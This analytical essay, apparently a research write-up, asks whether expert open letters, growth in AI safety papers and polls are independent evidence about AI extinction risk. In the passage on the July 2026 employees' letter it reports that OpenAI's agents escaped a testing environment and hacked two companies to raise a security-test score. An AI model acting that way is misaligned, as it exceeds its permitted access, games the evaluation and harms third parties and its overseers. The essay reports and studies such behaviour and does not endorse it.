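One could, for instance, ask 100 signatories to predict the scores of new AI models on fifty tests. Suppose the typical miss (the root-mean-square error) is 10 points for an individual and 4 points for the group's average. Squaring these gives 100 and 16, so averaging has cut the variance to 16 per cent. If the errors were independent, averaging would have cut it to 1 per cent. The group's average is therefore about as accurate as the average of six independent forecasters, and solving the formula for *r* gives 0.15.

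Nobody appears to have done this for either of the 2023 lists. There is some reason to think that *r* is well above zero for forecasts of what AI can do, because most of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 seem to have expected a famous mathematical proof decades later than it came.

The correlation between people's errors is harder to measure for extinction, because nobody can score a series of past answers. Using a correlation measured on test scores means assuming that errors about catastrophe are equally correlated. They could easily be more so, since forecasters get regular feedback on test scores and none on extinction. The figure of 0.1 is therefore only an illustration. 350 people would count as about 78 independent judgements if the correlation were 0.01, and about three if it were 0.3.

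### Opinions that people held before they signed

A burst of signatures can come from people who copied one another or from people who had held the same opinion for years. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its preamble to the extinction statement that people found it difficult to voice concerns about AI risk, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared them. Common knowledge means that everyone knows a fact and also knows that the others know it.

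Many researchers were worried well before the statement. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, 48 per cent of respondents, or about 268 people, gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10 per cent chance. Organisers could therefore have filled most of a list of 350 without changing anybody's mind.

Old publications can show whether a particular signatory fits this description. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a machine by rewarding it), signed both documents. He told Struckman and Kupiec about the last section of his textbook, which discusses machines that achieve the goal people gave them in a way that nobody wanted. The current edition came out in 2018, so he clearly didn't get the worry from the other signatories. Schneier never had a hidden fear of extinction for his signature to reveal. In a 2018 book, he wrote that he was "less worried about AI" than about other technologies.

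The letter did not make opinions less independent if people already held them, but those opinions could still have a common origin. In the same section, Barto cites Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who warned about badly chosen goals in the mid-twentieth century, and Bengio got the argument from a draft of Russell's book. Two people who became worried in 2019 after reading the same book will share its mistakes in 2023, even if they have never discussed the subject with each other.

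### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. As The Decoder points out, the statement calls for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a stop or a pause. Someone who thought the current pace was fine could therefore sign it. One signatory, Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic, wrote that he did not yet consider the pace dangerous but wanted the option to slow down.

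The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list that evening, along with comments by 70 of the signatories (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The copy has 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

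These people knew things that outsiders did not. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of training for Anthropic's models, wrote that the models were doing more of the work every month, including designing and analysing experiments, and that this had significantly sped up the company's progress. His colleague Alex Cloud had stopped writing his own code within the past year. Outsiders in 2026 could not watch Anthropic train its next model, whereas in 2023 they could try the same chatbot as most signatories of the pause letter. The insiders' signatures therefore deserve more weight as evidence that AI research was speeding up, though they learned less from their access about whether people would lose control of the result.

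The signatories also had a great deal in common. On 21 July, a week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a security test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was rattled. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, gave the break-in as a reason for signing. The incident was real evidence, but everyone who signed because of it was responding to the same event.

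They also shared offices. An anonymous Anthropic employee described a debate inside the companies over whether AI would advance itself beyond human control in two years or in four. People who hear that debate every day may come to assume that the answer lies between two and four years.

About a third of all possible pairs of signatories on the first day had the same employer. For a rough estimate, suppose that errors have a correlation of 0.2 between colleagues and 0.05 between people at different companies. The average correlation is then 0.1, and under the formula the 1,134 signatories count as about ten independent judgements. If the correlation were 0.05 for every pair, they would count as about 20. The signatories' inside knowledge makes their judgements better informed than an outsider's, but does not add to the number of independent ones.

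Signing probably took less courage than the number of employees who signed suggests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was near the top of the list, and OpenAI endorsed the letter's aim in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. An employee who wanted to please the boss therefore had a reason to sign. That reason hardly applies to the 267 people, nearly a quarter of the total, listed only as "Anonymous" with the name of their company.

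The comments suggest that the signatories did not simply repeat a shared opinion. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while its competitors advanced. An anonymous Meta employee thought people had exaggerated the most advanced models' hacking abilities but still feared attacks on hospitals. As with the pause letter, these differences make the list better evidence for the modest request that everyone signed than for any particular forecast of disaster.

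The lists also overlap, so adding them together would count some people twice. Amodei, Anca Dragan, John Schulman, Dawn Song and Wojciech Zaremba had signed the extinction statement three years earlier. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic drew a large audience that September, was already one of the 533 Anthropic employees on the July list.

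## Tell lasting research from fashion in AI safety

Three leading machine-learning conferences accepted 48 AI safety papers in 2022 and 744 in 2025. This growth might be better evidence than signatures on an open letter that experts take the danger seriously, because moving to a new research topic can take years of a career, while signing a letter takes a minute. But researchers may also move to a topic because it is easy to publish on, or because everyone they know is working on it.

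### How a research bandwagon forms

In 1969 the sociologist Diana Crane published an article called "Fashion in Science: Does It Exist?" The question is harder to answer for science than for clothes, because a scientist who changes topic can nearly always point to a new result or method. In *The functions and dysfunctions of "fashion" in science*, Barber complained that people dwell too much on the bad side of fashion. Barber says fashion comes partly from new ideas and methods, which are good reasons to change topic, but also from new professorships and the social problems of the time.

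Good and bad reasons can also work together. Fujimura found this in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* by interviewing and observing American cancer researchers up to 1986. Fujimura defines a bandwagon as large numbers of people, laboratories and organisations committing their resources to one approach to a problem. Here the approach was the theory that cancer starts when certain normal genes turn into cancer genes, or oncogenes. Biologists used the theory to choose which genes to study, and studied them with newly standardised techniques for copying and altering DNA. By 1982 they could follow recipes in a laboratory manual and order many of the materials by post.

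Fujimura calls the resulting projects "doable problems". A young scientist who needed publishable results quickly could expect to get them, whether or not they led to a cure. By 1984, Fujimura argues, researchers were taking up oncogene research mainly because so many others had. The US National Institutes of Health listed 54 oncogene projects in 1983 and 648 in 1987. It created the category in 1983, so some of the growth may have come from researchers learning to use the label.

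Machine learning researchers gained a similar combination of theory and tools after 2022. The theory was that training can leave a model with goals or habits its developers did not intend. The tools included models that anyone could download, cheap access to stronger ones, and shared sets of test questions. In 2020, a student needed OpenAI's approval to use GPT-3. Now a student could spend an afternoon trying to talk a chatbot out of its safety rules and have the beginnings of a paper, whether or not they believed that AI might cause a catastrophe.

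### When joining the crowd pays

In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher modelled scientists who choose an approach according to their own chance of getting credit. An invented example shows how researchers with the same motive can crowd into one topic without anyone making a mistake. Ten researchers each choose between two equally important problems. Each researcher has a 30 per cent chance of solving the first problem if they work on it, or a 10 per cent chance of solving the second. If more than one person solves a problem, each of them is equally likely to have solved it first and get the credit.

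Suppose nine of ten people choose the first problem and the tenth chooses the second. The chance that at least one of the nine solves the first problem is 96 per cent, so each has a 10.7 per cent chance of the credit. If one of them moved to the second problem, their chance would fall to 9.5 per cent. The tenth person has a 10 per cent chance, which would fall to 9.7 per cent if they joined the others. Nobody gains by moving, so the split of nine to one is stable.

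Together the ten solve 1.06 problems on average, but they would solve 1.24 if five worked on each problem. Too many people work on the popular problem, even though it is the easier one. Competition still does some good, because if all ten simply chose the easier problem, they would solve only 0.97 on average. Kitcher argued that a wish for credit can lead a few people to neglected approaches that pure truth-seekers would all avoid.

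Researchers also have a reason to stay with the crowd because an unpublished paper earns no credit. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists’ Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2015) analysed millions of biomedical abstracts and found that innovative papers were more likely to have a high impact, but not by enough to make up for the risk of failing to publish.

### Why fast communication can spread mistakes

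Crowding wastes effort, but it doesn't necessarily lead anyone to a false conclusion. In 2007 Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, showed how a research community can settle on a false conclusion. In his simulation, researchers choose between an old treatment that they know works half the time and a new one that is slightly better, though they can't be sure it is. In each round, everyone uses the treatment they think is better, and those who use the new one share their results with the colleagues they are connected to.

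When everyone was connected to everyone else, the group agreed sooner but was more likely to agree on the worse treatment. Suppose the new treatment works 51 per cent of the time. In a trial with ten patients, it has about a 35 per cent chance of curing fewer than five. If a few such trials come early and the whole community hears of them, everyone may go back to the old treatment, and nobody will collect the results that would correct the mistake. In a loosely connected community, somebody who hasn't heard about those trials is probably still testing the new treatment.

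Later work narrowed this result. Zollman showed in 2010 that researchers with strong initial convictions can protect a fully connected group in the same way, because they keep testing options that others have given up. But combining strong convictions with limited communication does harm, because people then stay divided for too long. Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found in 2017 that less communication helps only when the problem is hard, with few researchers, small trials and little difference between the options. Otherwise, more communication leads to faster agreement with little loss of accuracy.

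Machine learning researchers form a nearly fully connected network, because they post papers online as soon as they finish them and discuss them the same day. This is probably harmless for most questions. For example, thousands of people can check whether a new way of tricking chatbots works, and they can run it thousands of times. Zollman's concern applies to questions where tests are few and hard to interpret, such as whether a training method would stop a much more capable model from deceiving people. In his model, researchers drop a good idea too soon rather than hype a bad one, so the main harm from fashion may be that good ideas go unstudied.

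### How much the field has grown

A count of AI safety papers can mislead because AI research is growing fast overall. If the number of AI papers doubles from 10,000 to 20,000 while the number of safety papers goes from 200 to 500, the count of safety papers rises by 150 per cent, but their share rises by only 25 per cent, from 2 to 2.5 per cent of the total. The share is the better measure of whether researchers are turning towards the topic, though the count shows how much work there is to read.

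*How much of ML research is about AI safety* has the most useful figures. It used a language model to read the title and abstract of every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. Its 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, but the three conferences have similar shares of safety papers.

| Conference year | Safety papers as a share of all papers | Number of safety papers | Number of all papers |
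|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (two conferences) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Between 2022 and 2025 the count rose more than fifteenfold and the share about sixfold. The share had its largest relative increase in 2024, when an effect of ChatGPT should appear. Two of the three 2023 conferences had deadlines before February 2023, while authors submitted all the 2024 papers at least nine months after the launch. The share had also tripled between 2019 and 2022, though from only nine papers.

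Safety's share of AI research looks flatter under a broader definition. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counts English-language articles across AI research. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* found about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, with annual output up 315 per cent over the period. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, with a rise of 312 per cent. Safety made up about 2 per cent of AI research in both periods. But ETO's *How we define AI safety* says the count includes work on bias, explainability and the testing of systems in use, so a paper on a credit-scoring program that treats women unfairly would qualify. Both counts also end before the jump of 2024.

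None of these figures covers workshops separately, and the conference count excludes them, along with the reports and blog posts where much safety research appears. NeurIPS held a workshop on machine-learning safety in December 2022, which its organisers had planned before ChatGPT came out.

The number of people who work on safety full time has grown much more slowly than the number of papers. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese estimated that the technical field had the equivalent of about 300 full-time staff in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. Staff in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work grew from about 100 to 500. These are rough guesses based on websites and publications, and the later estimate includes more organisations. The 2025 technical estimate of 604 is about 25 per cent above the 484 that McAleese's 2022 model predicted.

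The founding dates in McAleese's list of organisations suggest that the publicity of 2023 affected policy work more than technical work. The list has 14 technical organisations founded in 2022, ten in 2023 and 15 in 2024. It has four, seven and 11 non-technical organisations founded in the same years. Such a list could easily miss organisations that soon closed, but that would affect both kinds.

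### Old work under a new name

Technical staff at dedicated safety organisations doubled while conference papers on safety multiplied by 15, so most of the new papers must have come from people outside those organisations. The share of papers linked to a known safety organisation or funder also fell, from five of nine in 2019 to 150 of the 954 from 2026 whose full text was available. Either mainstream researchers took up the subject, or they began to describe their existing work as safety.

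Researchers can easily relabel their existing work. McAleese counted 45 researchers in 2022 who listed "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar, and more than 300 three years later. A political scientist who has studied technology regulation for a decade could truthfully add that tag without changing their research.

If safety had kept its 2022 share of conference papers, there would have been about 118 safety papers in 2025 instead of 744. For relabelling to explain the whole rise in share, the other 626, or 84 per cent of the total, would have to be relabelled work. That seems too high, but a smaller proportion is plausible, because the language model classified papers using only their titles and abstracts, where authors say what their work is for. A better test would give readers only the methods and experiments. If they recognised 40 of the 48 papers from 2022 as safety research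 and 400 of the 744 from 2025, the real increase would be tenfold instead of fifteenfold.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) partly supports the sceptic. It uses keywords to count papers on "responsible AI", which includes privacy, fairness and transparency as well as safety. The share of such papers at these three conferences was close to 8 per cent in 2025 and had been flat since 2019. If that is right, safety research may have grown partly by drawing in people who would otherwise have written about neighbouring subjects. The keywords may also miss newer kinds of safety research, so some papers in the safety count may be missing from this one.

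In an early study of relabelling, *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues examined tests instead of papers. They combined many models' results on standard tests into a single score for general ability, then checked how closely the same models' results on safety tests followed that score. Some followed it very closely, including results on a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods and a test of moral judgement. Others did not, such as results on tests of resistance to users who try to get round a model's safety rules. A company could therefore make a bigger model and present its higher truthfulness score as progress on safety, which the researchers called *safetywashing*. Hendrycks had helped to create the test of moral judgement, so the finding counted against some of his own work.

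A safety test whose scores closely match general ability can still be useful, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer in that respect, but the improvement would have come without any safety research. Evidence since then suggests that some safety work does more than improve general ability. Stanford HAI cites recent studies in which making a model safer made it less accurate, which shouldn't happen if the safety score measured only general ability. Models that did well on a standard safety test also did worse when testers deliberately tried to provoke them, so a distinct weakness remained to work on.

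### Whether people stay and results hold up

A fashion should lose people once the next one arrives. The share of safety papers kept rising in 2024 and 2025, when the public was less worried about extinction than in early 2023, so the field has at least outlasted the first wave of publicity. But a steady supply of newcomers could hide a high rate of departures. The conference data could settle this, because every paper lists its authors. Many authors are students who leave research altogether, so the departure rate in safety has to be compared with the rate in another field. Suppose 1,000 people published their first safety paper in 2024 and only 250 published another within two years. If only 200 of 1,000 newcomers to image recognition published again on that subject, safety would have the higher retention rate.

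Lasting research should also change what people do. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two short clips looked more like one. They wanted a way to give machines goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used the same basic method to train ChatGPT, and other companies adopted it. The idea lasted partly because it made chatbots more useful, which makes it harder to argue that it made the world safer.

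Academic safety tests have had less effect. Almost all leading developers publish their models' scores on ability tests, but Stanford HAI found that they seldom report results on responsible-AI tests. Physics Today (1997) drew a similar contrast for technology in general, arguing that a product has to work to sell, but that fashions are as powerful in early proposals as anywhere in science.

How researchers respond to a disappointing result also helps distinguish lasting research from fashion. From late 2023 many took up sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a network's internal activity into parts that people can recognise as concepts. In March 2025 a team at Google DeepMind reported that a simpler method was better at detecting harmful requests, and said they would give sparse autoencoders lower priority. People who cared only about popularity would have had little reason to publish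 that. Anthropic published new work with a related method the same month, so the field did not abandon the approach all at once, as Zollman's researchers might have done.

### Which topics came before the crowd

Researchers who were already working on a topic in 2018 can't have chosen it because of the excitement of 2023. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), published nine months before ChatGPT came out, mapped research on robustness (whether a system copes with unfamiliar or hostile inputs), interpretability (what goes on inside it) and reward learning (how it can learn what people want). According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, work on robustness and interpretability had been growing much faster since about 2017.

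Interpretability is now the largest subject in the conference data, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019, and hostile inputs account for another 298. Research on scheming and deception started from almost nothing and has 34 papers. There was little point in testing whether a model could scheme before models could carry out plans, so the late start doesn't make this research a fad, but it does mean this check can't show whether the work will last.

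Early researchers may also have had a large share of the ideas. Crane-Hervé and Lécuyer (1969), in *La diffusion des innovations scientifiques*, examined 25 years of publications in one area of sociology. About a third of the innovations appeared when only 5 per cent of the area's eventual authors had published in it. If AI safety is similar, a fifteenfold rise in papers means a much smaller rise in new ideas.

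Shared funding may also have steered researchers, since 120 of the safety papers credit the foundation Open Philanthropy, 12 times as many as credit the next philanthropic funder.

### Good topics attract crowds too

Every sign of a bandwagon can also appear around an important discovery. Oncogene research offered career incentives and attracted eager students, as well as people who joined because others had, and it turned out to be largely right. Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus won a Nobel Prize in 1989 for tracing cancer genes in viruses to normal cells, and doctors now treat several cancers with drugs that block the proteins made by particular oncogenes, although the single cure that some enthusiasts hoped for has not appeared. Someone in 1984 could have seen correctly that many people had joined the field because it was popular, and still have been wrong to dismiss the science for that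 reason.

A crowd of researchers is weak evidence for or against a topic. Suppose 80 per cent of topics that deserve more attention eventually draw a crowd, and so do 40 per cent of topics that don't. A crowd then has a likelihood ratio of 2, which would raise the probability that a topic deserves more attention from 50 to 67 per cent. Finding that many newcomers had career motives would hardly change that estimate, because such motives are common in both kinds of topic, but a failed replication would change it much more.

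Even a field that passes every check may provide little evidence about extinction risk. Making chatbots harder to misuse would be worth doing even if there were no risk of losing control of AI. Only 48 of the 2,328 conference papers deal with scheming and deception, controlling models that may be untrustworthy, or models that researchers have deliberately given dangerous traits. That count excludes relevant work under other headings, such as the 164 papers on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. AI researchers' support for more safety research barely changed between 2022 and 2023, just before the share of safety papers nearly tripled. Better tools and more convenient problems could explain much of that growth, even if no one had become more afraid.

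## Find out what exposure alone does to concern

Researchers can take up AI safety without becoming more afraid, and public fear can rise even when people learn nothing new. Polls can't show how often this happened in 2023, because people who saw a lot of coverage also differed from others in age, interests and experience of chatbots. An experimenter can avoid this problem by randomly choosing who reads a warning.

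### Extinction headlines in an experiment

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that measured what exposure alone does to concern. They ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, of whom 1,500 were British and the rest American. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI threatening human existence. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in style.

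People who read the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe than the control group did. On a five-point scale, the difference was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, about what you would see if a quarter of readers had raised their rating by one point and the rest had not changed theirs. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the difference was 0.31 points, which could be chance given how many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested.

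Effects of this size can still show up in a poll. Suppose 30 per cent of people are one step below calling themselves concerned, and 28 per cent of them move up a step. The share who are concerned then rises by about 8 points, more than half of the 14-point rise that Pew measured between December 2022 and August 2023. The 30 per cent is invented and Pew asked a different question, but the example shows that a short burst of headlines could produce a substantial part of such a rise.

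The rating does not clearly measure fear, though. Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, and later recognised that this wording could combine different judgements. A reader might conclude that AI is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe without thinking one is likely.

In the first experiment, the extinction headlines also raised ratings of AI's ability to cause present harms by 0.18 points. This fits the idea that alarm spreads from one danger to another, but the effect was weaker in the third experiment and could have been chance. The experiments did not consistently support the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. All groups rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

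Participants in 2024 had lived through a year of such headlines, so the experiments may understate the effect of the first ones in early 2023. They may also overstate the lasting effect, because nobody asked the same people again a week later. A headline reporting that scientists are worried is itself slight evidence of risk, so even a randomised experiment of this kind doesn't isolate social contagion.

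Campaigners have found it hard to turn such effects into action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not moved people to sustained action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They found messages about jobs, relationships and mental health more promising. If fear of extinction were highly contagious, campaigns built around it should have done better.

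### An hour with a worried speaker

A talk gives people more to think about than five headlines. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares made his case for 13 minutes, then answered questions from Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department for about 35 minutes and from the audience for another 13. Kestin had collected counterarguments beforehand and asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing.

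*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability that AI will cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people who came, 89 answered both times. The median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range, and the average from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most respondents, 61 per cent, gave the same answer both times.

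| How much they had heard about the subject | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their estimates most, as both explanations of the 2023 rise would predict. Someone hearing an argument for the first time has more to learn from it and is also easier for a fluent speaker to sway. Newcomers also became more confident in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take the general link between changed estimates and greater confidence as a sign that people were updating their beliefs, but a persuasive speaker with a bad argument could have the same effect.

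People who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title are not typical, and this audience's average estimate before the talk was three times that of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk. Another 40 people answered the survey before the talk but not after it, perhaps because some had left unimpressed. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise was about 4 points instead of 6.

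Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, but this only compares the hypothesis that people in the audience were more likely to raise their estimates than to lower them with the hypothesis that they were equally likely to do either. It isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Testing whether the audience responded to good arguments or simply to hearing a speaker would require a second audience, chosen at random from the same people, that spent an hour with a speaker such as LeCun. If both audiences moved 6 points towards the speaker they heard, the change would be weak evidence about the quality of the arguments.

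### Months of argument that changed few minds

People with settled views are much harder to move. From June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, and later joined mixed teams where the two groups had to explain their reasoning to each other.

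After months of discussion, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed especially strongly and had them look for the evidence that would most change their minds. Neither group moved much towards the other. In results published in 2024, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent.

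These participants had far more exposure to the other side than any newspaper reader, so meeting worried people isn't enough to make everyone worried. But they knew that the organisers wanted reasoned forecasts, and many had public reputations for good judgement. Someone with no opinion and no reputation at stake might behave more like the Harvard newcomers. So contagion in 2023 could have been strong among people new to the subject and weak among those who had already thought about it. That would fit with the public becoming warier while AI researchers' estimates stayed the same.

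The form of a question can change people's answers far more than exposure does. In the study of college graduates that Grace discusses, giving examples of rare events cut estimates of extinction risk by a factor of nearly a million. Soares's talk raised the average odds by a factor of about 1.3. The lowest answer his audience could choose was "under 5 per cent", so someone who thought the chance was one in a million had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was one in 25. The change within one survey is still informative, because both sets of answers used the same boxes, but the level is much less informative.

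### Whether knowledge produces concern

If sceptics doubted AI risk only because they hadn't heard the arguments, exposure would educate them. Field (2025) tested this idea in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by asking 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning how well they knew certain AI safety terms, and whether they agreed with statements such as "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

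Only 21 per cent of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It refers to one of the main arguments for danger, Hinton's argument about machines seeking control because control helps with almost any goal. Respondents who knew less were also less concerned. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of those unfamiliar with it.

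Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. That may be true, but concern could also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Similarly, people who know what a rising sign is probably believe in astrology more than average, but we don't usually conclude that sceptics need to study it.

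The make-up of the sample could also produce the link. Safety researchers were about 9 per cent of respondents, and most of them came from the fellowship that supported the survey. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics. A few people who know all the terms and are very worried can create a correlation even if knowledge and worry are unrelated among everyone else. The correlation was also weak, as familiarity with instrumental convergence explained about 5 per cent of the variation in whether people thought the risks overstated.

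Field's survey also included an experiment that tested cause more directly. Each person read one of four texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings, including one by Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the effects were similar even though the texts were very different. With only 87 people left by that stage, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Hoes and Gilardi found. It therefore gives no support to the claim that sceptics would change their minds if they read more, though it doesn't show that reading has no effect.

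Other surveys show no consistent pattern. At Harvard, people who knew a lot about the subject started with much the same estimates as people who knew little, but ended with lower ones. MarketingProfs reported that in late 2024, 36 per cent of Americans were concerned about extinction, compared with 49 per cent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. Yet in a YouGov (2025) survey in June 2025, 51 per cent of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to be good for society, and 27 per cent expected it to be bad. People can be familiar with AI products, AI research or arguments about extinction, and each kind of familiarity may well affect concern differently.

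### Three resignations with very different audiences

Real warnings also vary in how many people they reach. Three researchers left leading AI companies and posted warnings on the social network X, and Lichtenberg collected figures on the posts' reach.

| Who resigned | Views | What they wrote | Public mood about data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | Hardly any opposition |
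| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours | "the world is in peril" | Turning into majority opposition |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 100 million within days | The companies were "gambling with our lives" | At least 71% opposed one in their area |

The view counts cover different lengths of time, and a view means only that the post appeared on a screen. Even so, Coxon reached roughly a hundred times as many people as Sharma, who had left the same company seven months earlier.

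Seniority does not explain the gap, because Leike had helped to lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable systems, while Coxon was a 27-year-old who had spent three years on the first stage of training models. The wording may explain some of it. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but Leike complained about a company's priorities, while Coxon's opening lines accused both companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence (Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*). Coxon's accusation is easier to grasp and more frightening. In an interview with CBS News (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, 2026), Coxon compared AI's development to *Terminator*, an image already familiar to most viewers.

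Coxon's post contained no new test result, but colleagues quickly added statements of their own. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote that he put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent and that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Outsiders can learn from Hubinger's statement about the plan, because he was in a position to know whether one existed and had little to gain by saying that it didn't. His extinction estimate is harder to interpret, because if he had held it for years, he could have published it in response to the post without anything about AI having changed.

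Not everyone with access to information agreed. Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that AI researchers backed the warning while the Pentagon rejected it.

The background evidence had also changed. Between Sharma's resignation and Coxon's, OpenAI's agents escaped from their testing environment and AI companies' employees published the July letter. Readers in September therefore had a recent example, not available to readers in February, of machines doing something their makers had not intended.

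Lichtenberg gives most weight to anger about data centres, the huge buildings that house AI companies' computers. Several trackers found that opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026. By September, 77 per cent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity prices, and the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, had moved to pause or restrict construction. People who already resented the industry may have been glad to share a post by an insider who called it reckless. If so, some of Coxon's audience was drawn by anger about electricity bills, which isn't evidence that AI could cause human extinction.

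The three resignations differed in at least four ways, so nobody can say how much each difference mattered. The differences may also have been small. In the branching model described earlier, if each share triggers an average of 0.999 further shares instead of 0.9, the total rises from 10 to 1,000. People need to become only 11 per cent readier to share a post for it to be shared a hundred times as much. An early boost from a popular account or X's algorithm could also make a great difference.

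An experiment could partly test this by showing people Coxon's post, with Hubinger's reply and a news item about electricity prices each added at random. If the reply raised their estimates of the risk and the news item raised only their wish to share the post, the endorsement would have worked as evidence, while anger about prices would have only helped spread the post.

### What Americans said after Coxon's post

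Within days, from 13 to 15 September, pollsters surveyed 2,064 adults. Of these, 17 per cent said AI was "almost certain" to destroy humanity, 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent called it moderate, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Three days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people and wanted to slow its development but not stop it.

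Most Americans had given similar answers a year earlier, so Coxon can't be credited with all of this concern. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 survey in which 53 per cent thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. In May 2026, four months before the post, a YouGov poll (2026) found that 71 per cent thought AI was developing too fast.

| When | What people said | Share | Reported by |
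|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% | SmarterArticles |
| May–June 2026 | Human extinction because of AI is likely, but AI is not one of my top two issues | 25% of voters | The Argument |
| 13–15 September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% | The Express Tribune |
| Late September 2026 | I am concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |

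If the table were read as a series, fear would appear to halve by early summer and then nearly triple. The early-summer figure omits the few voters who thought extinction likely and named AI as a top issue, but adding them would raise it by only about 2 points. Much of the apparent change must come from the wording of the questions, since someone can see a "moderate risk" of an event without thinking it likely.

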